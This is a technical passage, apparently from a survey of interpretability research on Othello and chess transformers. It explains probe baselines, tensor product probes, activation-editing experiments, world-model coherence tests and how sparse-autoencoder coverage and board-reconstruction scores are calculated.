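Probe scores also depend on the size of the training set. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, many fewer than in the original work, and therefore treats their accuracies and normalised scores as lower bounds. This hardly affects the linear player-relative probe, which is already close to the ceiling, but it does affect the non-linear black/white probe. That probe reached 89.2% accuracy, which is 45% of the possible gain over the placement baseline. Against the same baseline, the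 98.3% that Li and colleagues obtained would be about 92% of the possible gain. The two accuracies come from different test positions, but the difference is large enough that the 45% probably reflects the amount of training data more than the network.

The floor is harder to choose. Garg notes that a summary which estimated flips by rule of thumb would raise the floor and lower every normalised score. Summaries could be made more elaborate with no natural stopping point, until one was a program that plays Othello. The 92% means that the network's activations contain, in linear form, nearly all the information that flips add to placement. A score with a different floor would measure something different, so Garg recommends declaring the floor before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors when no single one is obvious.

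An average over the board also mixes squares that differ greatly in how well they test whether the network computes flips. A disc in a corner can never flip, because no line runs through a corner with squares on both sides. Its colour depends only on who placed it, so a probe's accuracy there is no evidence that the network computes flips. Early positions are also a weak test, because few flips have happened yet. Scoring only the discs that have changed colour at least once would be more demanding than scoring all 64 squares.

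Garg's floors cover Othello but not chess. A placement floor for chess would probably be high too, since a PGN move names the piece and the square where it lands, and pieces don't change colour. Until someone measures one, the 75% from Karvonen's untrained networks is the nearest substitute, and the Othello comparison suggests it may be too low.

Outside board games, a normalised score can overturn a strong result. Probes that read a user's age from the activations of the language model Llama-2-Chat had a published accuracy of 0.98. Garg found that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations also reached 0.98, because the conversations had been written to reveal the user's age. In Othello with player-relative labels, an accuracy of 0.98 is about 17 percentage points above the placement floor.

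### One probe for the whole board

The standard procedure trains 64 classifiers that share nothing. But the squares are places on one grid, and "mine" ought to mean much the same thing on D4 as on E5. In Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, the probe has one vector for each square and one for each state, and every square uses the same three state vectors. (The paper calls the states colours, though they are mine, theirs and empty.)

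The probe works in two steps. A linear map M turns the activation x into a small table of numbers, B = M(x), which does not depend on the square in question. The score for square s having state c is then

r_s^T B f_c

where r_s is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the state. The design comes from Smolensky's tensor product representations of 1990, a scheme for storing pairs such as "D4 is mine" in one array by multiplying a vector for the place with a vector for whatever fills it, and adding up the products.

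Lee and colleagues reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square vector and two per state vector. This used 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Accuracy was lower with only one number per state vector. With two numbers, the main direction of variation separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates "mine" from "theirs". A variant with one vector per row and one per column, instead of one per square, needed 65,670 weights.

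Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe under one protocol, on 20,000 games split by game, with the same layer and labels. The tensor product probe scored 0.9920 and the separate linear probes 0.9937, so the tensor product probe misread about one more square in every nine boards. Sharing the state vectors therefore cuts the number of weights by 42% with very little loss of accuracy.

The division into squares and states fits the probe directions better than generic compression does. Many large tables of weights can be compressed, so Lee and colleagues checked this by compressing the linear probes with truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the best approximation of a matrix for a given number of components. With the same number of weights, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about 50% more weights to reach 99%.

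The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues looked up the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of them were true neighbours on the board. In 2022, Li and colleagues had plotted the weights of their probes and found a rough grid, but a jumbled grid also appeared for the untrained network. To control for this, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations, made by giving every combination of square and state a random vector and adding up the 64 vectors for each real board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial activations, and 3% for artificial activations in which each square's state was also random. Part of the pattern therefore comes from the way Othello boards look, but the network seems to add to it.

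The individual numbers in these vectors mean little on their own. Cao and colleagues point out that one can transform the state vectors and undo the transformation in M without changing any prediction. When they changed the random seed, the angle between two state vectors moved from 131° to 105°, while the accuracy stayed the same. The same applies to the square vectors, so the comparison with the controls is more informative than any single similarity.

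With a full 64 numbers per square, the tensor product probe is just the linear probes in another form, and with slightly fewer, its parameters still yield nearly the same 192 directions. Lee and colleagues therefore conclude only that the directions have shared structure. They do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or keeps squares and states in separate parts of its activations. The method also requires the researcher to know beforehand that the world consists of squares and states, so it relies more on human assumptions than an ordinary probe does.

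### Comparing language models with each other

Yuan and Søgaard object to probing altogether. They argue that a probe can pick up accidental correlations and doesn't show how the information is arranged as a whole, including the spatial relations between squares. They propose comparing networks with one another instead. If models with different architectures learn the same internal arrangement from the same games, that arrangement probably reflects the game and not the architecture.

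The researchers fed the same partial games to two models and recorded each model's final hidden layer as a set of vectors, F₁ and F₂. They then looked for a linear map W that brings WF₁ as close as possible to F₂, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets after mapping. In the supervised version, they trained the map on 1,000 games in which they had paired corresponding moves. In the unsupervised version, which used no pairs, they trained a second network to identify which model each vector came from, and trained the map to make that impossible. They then refined the map with further rounds of matching. Both techniques were developed to align the vocabularies of different human languages.

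Yuan and Søgaard report high similarity between the models and up to 99% accuracy in the unsupervised setting, and consider this stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. It is evidence that the result does not depend on one architecture, but it is less clear that the models share a representation of the board. The final layer comes directly before the prediction, and all the models learned to predict the same legal moves, which alone might make their final layers similar. The models would also share information about the number of moves played and the location of the latest move. Cosine similarity, like accuracy, should be compared with a baseline, and the natural baseline would be the similarity that remains after matching models on these simpler quantities.

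After training on the full set of random games, each of their models made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. With only 2,000 random games for training, between 34% and 77% of single moves were illegal. Starting from a model already trained on human language often made the results worse. A researcher who wants to use a different architecture as a testbed should expect to need millions of games, and can train from random weights.

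### Probes as a reference for sparse autoencoders

An SAE has a harder task than a probe because it is trained without labels. It learns a separate feature for the square D4 only if doing so helps describe the activations sparsely.

For a single feature of a standard SAE, one can say exactly how the two are related. The feature is active above a threshold k (zero or higher) when

w · (x − b_d) + b > k

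where w is the feature's row of encoder weights, b its bias and b_d the constant that the SAE subtracts from every activation. This is a linear rule for sorting activations into two groups. A linear probe with a suitable threshold is the same kind of rule, so no single feature can beat the best possible linear probe for a property on the same data. A probe trained in the usual way only approximates that best rule, because its training maximises the probability of the right label and not the F1 score, but on the Othello and chess boards it is so close to perfect that the difference hardly matters.

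The limit is less strict for board reconstruction, which pools many features. A square counts as "mine" if any one of several features indicates it, and this combination of linear rules is not itself linear, so a dictionary could in principle do better than a linear probe. There is little room for improvement on piece positions, where the probe is already near 99%, but there is more on chess properties such as forks and pins, where linear probes do worse.

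A probe's accuracy of 99% on all squares is not comparable to an SAE's F1 of 0.6 on occupied squares, because the two scores use different metrics and different sets of squares. To compare the two methods, the researcher has to compute the probe's F1 as well, on the same layer and positions and with the same squares left out.

Used this way, the probe provides a target score for an SAE's dictionary rather than competing with it, because a probe needs labels for training and an SAE needs them only for scoring. Li and colleagues had to choose labels before training a linear probe, and their choice made the probe fail. An SAE trained on the same activations would have learned the same features whichever labels they chose, and only its score would have changed.

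## Testing whether the network uses the decoded board

A probe that reads 99% of squares correctly shows that the board is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it to choose a move. Training the network to predict moves doesn't erase information that the predictions don't need. Some of what a probe finds may be left over from the transcript, since a probe can identify many squares even in an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal move, but they left for later work a test of whether changing the activations along the probes' directions would change the network's play.

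Researchers usually test whether the network uses the decoded board by intervening on its activations. They change an activation so that the probe decodes a different board, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board.

### The test, step by step

Suppose Black has opened with C4 and White is about to move. White's only disc is on E5. The experimenter wants to know what the network would predict if D4 were white too. Asterisks mark White's legal moves.

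```
      as played              D4 changed to white
     B  C  D  E  F            B  C  D  E  F
3    .  *  .  *  .       3    .  .  .  *  .
4    .  B  B  B  .       4    *  B  W  B  *
5    .  *  B  W  .       5    .  *  B  W  .
6    .  .  .  .  .       6    .  .  *  .  .
```

1. Run the network on the transcript and stop at a chosen layer.
2. Add a multiple of the probe's "D4 is mine" direction to the residual stream. ("Mine" means white here because White is to move.) Repeat this at the later layers.
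3. Use a program to find the legal moves on the altered board. C3 is no longer legal, and B4, D6 and F4 have become legal, so there are now five legal moves.
4. Take the network's five highest-ranked moves. Count the illegal ones among them and the legal ones missing from them.
5. Make the same count for the unedited network, still using the altered board as the answer key.

The list of predictions is always as long as the list of legal moves, so each wrong move displaces a right one and adds two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means one wrong move in every 20 cases. In the example, an unedited network would probably still rank C3, C5 and E3 highest. If its next two choices were also illegal on the altered board, it would have three wrong moves and three missing ones, or six errors.

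### Results on Othello

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that produced unreachable boards. The board above is unreachable, because after one move the board always has four black discs and one white disc. Unreachable boards are the harder test, since the network cannot have seen any game that led to one.

Their probe was non-linear, so it had no single direction to add. They instead adjusted the activation x by gradient descent:

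x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the altered board, L is the probe's prediction loss and α is the step size. The update works like a step of probe training, except that it changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed. Nanda and colleagues used linear probes, so they could make each edit with one vector addition.

| Edit | Source | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
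|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "flipped" direction for a disc that has just flipped | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

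These results clearly show that the network uses something very close to what the probes read. Late in the game, its predictions sometimes match the legal moves before the whole board is readable, so a cruder calculation may also contribute. The result after move 30 shows that the board representation must still affect the final prediction then.

The "flipped" edit removed 71% of the errors, while changing a disc's colour removed 96%. The "flipped" edit may have removed fewer because it left the same square's "mine" and "theirs" directions unchanged, so the network could still use the true board.

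Both groups had to edit several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the next layer restored its original colour. The network stopped undoing the edit only after they repeated it at later layers. This can happen because attention heads can bring in unedited information from earlier moves, and the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. The best results came from editing every layer from layer 4 to the last. Starting earlier disturbed layers that had no reliable board yet, and starting much later left too few layers to work out the new legal moves. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

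An edit can also change squares that the experimenter meant to leave alone, since one vector encodes all 64. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for this, but it made no clear difference. The average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, and it did not consistently rise or fall as the penalty got stronger.

### Editing a chess network

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran the test on chess and added useful controls. They trained a 12-layer network on Lichess games in UCI notation. In each test, they subtracted the probe's direction for the piece the network was most likely to move, on the square it occupied, which should remove that piece from the network's representation of the board. They then measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were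 legal without the piece.

| Vector added | Board used for grading | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| none | original | 99.7% |
| none | piece removed | 41.0% |
| from the linear probe | piece removed | 88.8% |
| from probes built on an SAE | piece removed | about 41% |
| the activation from six tokens later | board six tokens later | 62.0% |

In the baseline (second row), an unedited network scores 41.0% because some of its probability goes to other pieces. The linear probe's edits close about 81% of the gap between 41.0% and 99.7%.

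Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the probe's. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vectors, compared with 0.05% with the probe's, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its length.

This test is easier than the one for Othello. Removing a chess piece mostly takes moves away, so a network could do well just by no longer proposing moves for that piece. On the altered Othello board above, the network also has to find three new moves. Davis and colleagues give a single harder example in chess. After 1.e4 d5, the network put 75.8% of its probability on the e4 pawn capturing on d5. They edited four squares at once to put Black's d and e pawns on d7 and e5, which left the e4 pawn with no legal move. The network then put 76% on moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing on moving the e4 pawn.

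The size of the push also matters. Davis and colleagues scaled each vector to half the length of the normalised activation. Much smaller pushes did little, and pushes ten times as large produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength should fall exponentially as the transcript gets longer to keep the output valid. An edit may therefore fail on long games only because it is the wrong size.

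### Edits made with sparse autoencoders

The SAE row in the table comes from two methods. In the first, Davis and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's feature activations and used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a vector in the residual stream. In the second, they averaged the feature activations over positions where a property was true, did the same where it was false, and used the difference. Both methods beat the unedited network by a margin that was statistically significant but too small to be useful. The article's abstract reports a 41% success rate, which is misleading without the baseline, because the unedited network scores almost the same.

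Davis and colleagues suggest that nothing in an SAE's training pushes it to divide activations by piece and square. That is plausible, but these SAEs may also have been too sparse. They used an average of 14 features per input, too few to give every piece its own active feature in most test positions, which had far more than 14 pieces on the board. The result is good evidence against using these SAEs as editing tools, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

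Both methods also combine many features into one vector, so neither tests what a single feature does. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did test single features in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained transformers to solve mazes, used SAEs to find features for the connections between cells, and intervened on those features. Activating a feature was easier than suppressing one, possibly because suppressing a feature leaves other traces of the same connection in place, much as Othello-GPT could restore an edited disc. If so, a researcher who only switches features off will underestimate how much they matter.

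### One notation, several sets of rules

A successful edit shows that a direction affects the output. The MetaOthello experiments by Chawla and colleagues are a good reason not to conclude that the probe has also found the exact direction the network uses.

They define a game by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for updating the board. Changing these gives different games with the same notation:

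- **Classic** is ordinary Othello.
- **NoMidFlip** has the same start and the same rule for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If Black traps white discs on B1, C1 and D1, then C1 stays white.
- **DelFlank** starts with the discs spread out, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board.
- **Iago** has the same rules as Classic but a scrambled vocabulary, so the token for one square in Classic means another square in Iago.

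The same moves can therefore lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues trained some networks on a single game and others on equal mixtures of two games, with 20 million transcripts of each game. The mixtures contain no indication of which game a transcript comes from. All the networks learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

In each mixed network, the researchers trained a separate set of linear probes on each game's boards. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the two probes' directions for the same square and state had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank, it was only about 0.67, an angle of 48°. Yet editing DelFlank boards with the Classic probe worked nearly as well as editing them with DelFlank's own probe.

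Some geometry shows how this can happen. Let v be the direction that the network really uses and u the probe's direction, both of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.67. Then

u = 0.67v + 0.74w

where w is at right angles to v. A push of strength γ along u also pushes the activation by 0.67γ along v. If that is enough to change the network's reading of the square, and later layers don't respond much to w, then the edit succeeds. Many directions would pass the test, and some could be quite far from v.

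Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers with a strength of 5. They had not fully optimised the strength, and they note that their edits may push harder than necessary. Strong pushes make it harder to tell a good direction from a mediocre one. To argue for one exact direction, a researcher would want to find the weakest push that works for each candidate and show that a push along w alone does nothing. Without such tests, a successful edit shows only that the probe's direction overlaps substantially with one the network uses.

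An SAE feature shouldn't be judged by its similarity to a probe's direction. The cosine similarity between the two may be well below 1 even when the feature works just as well for changing how the network represents the square.

Chawla and colleagues looked for the rotation that best aligned each pair of probes. This raised the similarity between Classic and DelFlank above 0.90 in most layers, compared with a baseline of 0.68 for random sets of directions aligned the same way. The similarity between Iago and Classic rose from about 0.03, no better than chance, to 0.98. Applying a single rotation to the activations for a Classic transcript, at any of the first seven layers, also made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. So the network had learned the same board structure in two orientations, one for Classic and one for Iago.

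### How one network handles two boards

If Classic and NoMidFlip share a board representation, the network still has to predict well when a transcript is legal in both games but produces a different board in each. The best prediction is an average of the two games' next-move distributions, weighted by how likely each game is. If the games are equally likely and Classic has 10 legal moves while NoMidFlip has 8, a move legal only in Classic should get a probability of 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05, and a move legal in both should get 0.05 + 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.11.

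Chawla and colleagues found that the two probes' directions differed most for the squares where the two games most often disagree. In the last layer, the probability of disagreement explained 95% of the variation between squares. They also traced a small pathway that separates the games. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal about the squares where the boards disagree, one attention head in layer 5 passes it on, and the layer-5 MLP uses it.

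They then steered this pathway on transcripts that fitted both games, and measured how the network divided its probability among moves legal in only one of them. Classic's share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards Classic and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect. Switching the pathway off barely changed average performance on ordinary games, where the probability on legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

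Classic and DelFlank work differently, because random DelFlank games soon stop looking like Classic ones. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still fit both sets of rules at move 10. On longer transcripts that fit both, the DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 fell to 67%, while the Classic probe's stayed at about 99%, so the network was in effect processing these games as Classic. Steering at layer 5 had no effect on these transcripts, but steering at layer 2 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%.

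Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so some details, such as which head carries the signal, may vary between training runs. The DelFlank probe is still a useful warning, because it did very well on ordinary DelFlank games but badly on rare but legal transcripts.

### Different moves, same board

Interventions test whether the board affects the prediction, but not whether the network treats two transcripts alike when they lead to the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for this that use only the network's predictions.

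They treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with fixed rules for which state each move leads to. Two transcripts that reach the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, but if they reach different states, there must be at least one continuation, possibly many moves long, that only one of them allows.

Checking one move at a time can fail to reveal that a model doesn't track the board at all. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states because a column is illegal only once it is full.

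Their tests count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold (0.01 in the main experiments). They then look for the shortest continuations that the model accepts after one transcript and rejects after the other.

- **Compression** uses two transcripts that reach the same state. There should be no such continuations, so a pair scores 1 if the model has none and 0 if it has any.
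- **Distinction** uses two transcripts that reach different states. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that the model finds.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games did badly on both. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the championship network did not treat the two openings as equivalent.

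They also ran a detour test, replacing some of the network's chosen moves with other legal moves and letting it continue. The random-game network still produced nearly perfect games. The championship network failed immediately, and Cao and colleagues describe most of its games as invalid even when only a small fraction of the moves was replaced.

The championship network did clearly worse than the other on both legal moves and probe accuracy, so Vafa and colleagues overstate the similarity when they write that the two score about the same on earlier measures. But those measures gave little indication of how badly the championship network would cope with unfamiliar moves.

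### How a good probe score can hide an incoherent model

In the clearest example, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for routes through Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. Some networks learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths on maps with altered distances ("noisy"), and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy for intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
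|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could decode the location from the random-walk network's activations 99% of the time, yet the network treated two routes to the same state differently in about half of cases. Both results are possible because a probe reads only a few directions in the activation. Two routes can give the same values along those directions but different values elsewhere, and the predictions will differ if later layers also use those other values. The same could happen in a board-game network with a perfect probe score and successful interventions.

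Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions. They then drew a second map from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors. This map was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain the impossible streets.

In the detour test, 99% of the shortest-path network's routes were valid when there were no detours. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each step, only 69% were. Its training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so at that rate roughly two thirds of routes would have no detour. The network therefore seems to have failed on most routes that had one. For the random-walk network, 97% of routes were valid at a detour rate of 50%, and 74% at a rate of 75%. In both Manhattan and Othello, training on random moves produced the more robust network, probably because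 it covers many more ways of reaching each state.

The compression test is very strict, however. If a move has a probability of 0.011 after one transcript and 0.009 after the other, the pair scores zero at the main threshold. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds and acceptance rules. The test is also harder to interpret for networks trained on human games. Karvonen's chess network learned to estimate the players' skill from their moves, and two openings that reach the same board may suggest players of different strength, so a network could be right to predict different moves after each. The detour test doesn't have this problem because it requires only legal moves, so the championship network's failure on that test is better evidence that it never learned to track the board reliably.

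Davis and colleagues compared their chess network's activations for boards it had reached by at least ten different move sequences. For each layer, they measured how far the average cosine similarity between sequences with the same board exceeded the average for activations in general. The excess grew from 0.04 at the input to 0.70 after the last layer. They conclude that the representation does not depend on the path. But the comparison shows only that activations for the same board are more alike than average, not that they are the same. Different sequences that reach the same chess position also usually share most of their moves and have similar lengths, which could explain some of the similarity. A fairer comparison would use different boards reached after the same number of moves, with most of those moves in common.

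## Computing coverage and board reconstruction

Probes can read the board from the activations of the random-game Othello network and the chess network, and editing that board representation changes the moves the networks predict. Researchers can therefore test how much of the board a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers from the same activations without labels. Karvonen and colleagues use two scores for this. *Coverage* is high when the SAE has a separate feature for each board property, and *board reconstruction* is high when its features together are enough to rebuild the board.

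Scoring one dictionary takes less than five minutes. Papers that use these scores describe the calculation slightly differently, and one of the differences changes coverage by a factor of 1.5.

### Turning a feature into a detector

A board property is true or false, while a feature's activation is zero or some positive number. To compare them, the researcher picks a fraction t and counts feature i as on at activation x when

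f_i(x) > t × f_i^max

where f_i^max is the largest activation of that feature in a big sample of positions. At t = 0, any activation above zero counts as on. At t = 0.2, the activation has to exceed a fifth of the maximum. Karvonen and colleagues try ten values of t, from 0 to 0.9, and the best is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

Setting each feature's cut-off at a fraction t of its maximum lets one value of t work for features with very different scales. But the maximum depends on a single extreme position. If one unusual game doubles a feature's maximum from 10 to 20, the cut-off at t = 0.2 rises from 2 to 4, and the feature is now off at some positions where it used to be on. This can happen at any t except 0, so the maxima should come from a large sample, and every dictionary in a comparison should use the same one.

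The next step is to compute the detector's F1 score for a property. Precision is the share of the detector's firings at which the property is true, and recall is the share of the property's true positions at which the detector fires. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2 × (positions where the feature is on and the property is true) / (positions where the feature is on + positions where the property is true)

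This formula leaves out positions where the feature is off and the property is false. That suits board properties, since most are false in most positions.

### Coverage

1. Fix a value of t.
2. For each property, compute the F1 of every feature in the dictionary.
3. Keep the highest of these scores for each property.
4. Average the kept scores over all properties.
5. Repeat for the other values of t and report the best average.

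With G for the set of properties and φ_i,t for feature i as a detector at threshold t, this is

coverage = max over t of (1/|G|) × Σ_g max over i of F1(φ_i,t ; g)

Coverage is 1 only if every property has a perfect detector. The same feature can be the best match for several properties, and features that match no property don't lower coverage. With a dictionary of 8,192 features, the 128 Othello properties and the ten thresholds, the calculation compares about 10 million F1 scores.

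### Board reconstruction

This score needs two sets of games, and Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 for each.

1. Fix a value of t.
2. On the training games, compute the precision of every feature for every property. Label the feature with each property that it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95.
3. At each position of the test games, predict that a property is true if at least one feature with that label is on. Predict that all other properties are false.
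4. Compute the F1 of the predicted board against the true board.
5. Average over the test positions.

If P(x) is the predicted board and b(x) the true one, the score at a given t is

board reconstruction = (1/|D_test|) × Σ_x F1(P(x) ; b(x))

A feature can have many labels or none. Labels don't depend on recall, so a feature that fires on only one board in a thousand still gets a label if it is reliable when it fires. Karvonen and colleagues stress that another rule for recovering the board could give qualitatively different results.

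A weakness of this rule is that errors can add up. Suppose ten features are labeled "knight on f3", and each fires at 100 positions, 95 of which have a knight on f3. If those 95 positions are the same for all ten features but the 5 errors are different for each, there are 95 + 50 = 145 positions where at least one feature fires, and the combined prediction has a precision of only 66%. A larger dictionary can therefore lose precision as it gains recall, even if every label passes the 95% test.

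### A worked example

This example uses four chess properties: a white pawn on e4, a white knight on f3, a white bishop on c4 and a white rook on f1. Other pieces on the board don't matter. The invented dictionary below has four features, each with a maximum activation of 10.

| Position | True properties | A: pawn and knight | B: pawn and bishop | C: knight and rook | D: rook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
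| 1 | pawn, knight | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | pawn, knight | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | pawn, knight | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | pawn, bishop | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | pawn, bishop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | pawn, bishop | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | knight, rook | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 | knight, rook | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | knight, rook | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | rook | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Feature A is on exactly when the pawn is on e4 and the knight is on f3. Feature D responds to the rook but also activates faintly in two positions without it.

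We first compute coverage at t = 0. Feature A is on at three positions, the pawn is on e4 at six, and both are true at three, so A's F1 for the pawn is 2 × 3 / (3 + 6) = 0.67. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Property | True at | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pawn on e4 | 6 positions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| knight on f3 | 6 positions | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
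| bishop on c4 | 3 positions | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| rook on f1 | 4 positions | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The average of the last column is 0.80.

For board reconstruction, the example uses the same ten positions for labelling and testing, which a real evaluation should not do. At t = 0, feature A has a precision of 1 for both the pawn and the knight, so it gets both labels. B gets "pawn" and "bishop", and C gets "knight" and "rook". D gets no label, because the rook is in place at only four of the six positions where D is on. These labels rebuild the first nine boards perfectly. On the tenth, no labelled feature is on, so the predicted board is empty and its F1 is 0, which brings the average F1 over the ten boards to 0.90.

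Whenever feature A is active, both the pawn and the knight are in place. Its F1 is low for both because each piece is also in place on three boards where the other is missing. If we delete A from the dictionary, coverage stays at 0.80, since B is just as good for the pawn and C for the knight. But board reconstruction drops from 0.90 to 0.60, because no other feature identifies the pieces on the first three boards. Karvonen and colleagues use this kind of feature to explain why real chess dictionaries score much higher on reconstruction than on coverage for piece positions.

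Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. For the property "White could give check with the next move", the best feature had an F1 of 0.54, but few features reached 95% precision, and the reconstruction score was only 0.27. A feature with 80% precision can add a lot to coverage but nothing to reconstruction.

Coverage can favour features that are wrong more often than they are right. Suppose a feature with an F1 of 0.6 is changed so that it also fires at some additional positions. Each additional firing adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and adds 2 to the numerator if the property is true there. F1 therefore rises whenever the property is true at more than 30% (half the current F1) of the additional positions. This may partly explain why low values of t usually give the best coverage.

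### One threshold for all properties, or one for each

The formula for coverage given above takes the best t after averaging. The published formula has the maximum over t inside the sum:

(1/|G|) × Σ_g max over t, i of F1(φ_i,t ; g)

Here each property can use its own threshold. In the accompanying text, however, Karvonen and colleagues describe trying each t and keeping the best coverage score, which means one threshold for all properties. Cao and colleagues, who scored their dictionaries with the same evaluation suite, also describe a single threshold.

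Choosing a separate threshold for each property never gives lower coverage than using one threshold t for all of them. For any property, the best F1 at a fixed t is at most the best F1 over all thresholds. Averaging over properties preserves this inequality for every t, including the one that gives the highest average. The two versions are equal only if a single threshold gives the best F1 for every property.

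In the worked example, the best threshold for the bishop differs from the best threshold for the rook. At t = 0.2, feature D loses its two faint activations and becomes a perfect rook detector, which raises the best score for the rook from 0.86 to 1. But feature B also loses its weak activation at position 5, so the best score for the bishop falls from 1 to 0.80. Coverage is 0.80 at t = 0 and 0.78 at t = 0.2, and no other single threshold gives more than 0.80. Using t = 0 for the bishop and t = 0.2 for the rook raises coverage to 0.83.

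Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained chess networks designed to have interpretable neurons and scored the neurons directly, with no SAE. They adopted the published formula for coverage, which uses the best feature and the best threshold for each property. If their code follows that definition, their scores have an advantage over scores computed with one threshold. The advantage is probably small, because the best thresholds tend to lie close together, but its size on real data is unknown because none of these papers reports both versions for the same dictionary.

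Board reconstruction has the same ambiguity, and it can matter more there. Karvonen and colleagues' formula takes the maximum over t inside the sum over test positions, so each board could use its own best threshold. In the example, t = 0 fails only on board 10 and t = 0.2 fails only on board 5. Either threshold alone gives 0.90, but choosing separately for each board gives 1.00. Scoring a dictionary this way would be generous, because choosing the best threshold for a board requires already knowing the board. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction formula has no maximum over t. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing one threshold on the training games and using it for every test board.

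### A feature that is always on

Suppose a feature is on at every position. It contains no information about the board, but its recall is 1 for every property. If a property is true in a share p of positions, the feature's precision is p, and

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A feature that fires in every position gets the highest F1 available without information about the board. If a board property holds in a share p of positions and a feature fires at random in a share q of them, the feature's precision is p and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2pq / (p + q), which grows with q. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves more generally that when a classifier gives every example the same score, predicting "yes" for all of them maximises the expected F1.

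| Share of positions where the property is true | On at random in 10% of positions | On at random in 50% | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A common property has a high F1 floor. An F1 of 0.70 would be impressive for a property that is true in 5% of positions, but for one that is true in half of them, always predicting "true" already scores about 0.67. In that case, 0.70 is only about a tenth of the way from the floor to a perfect score: (0.70 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.1.

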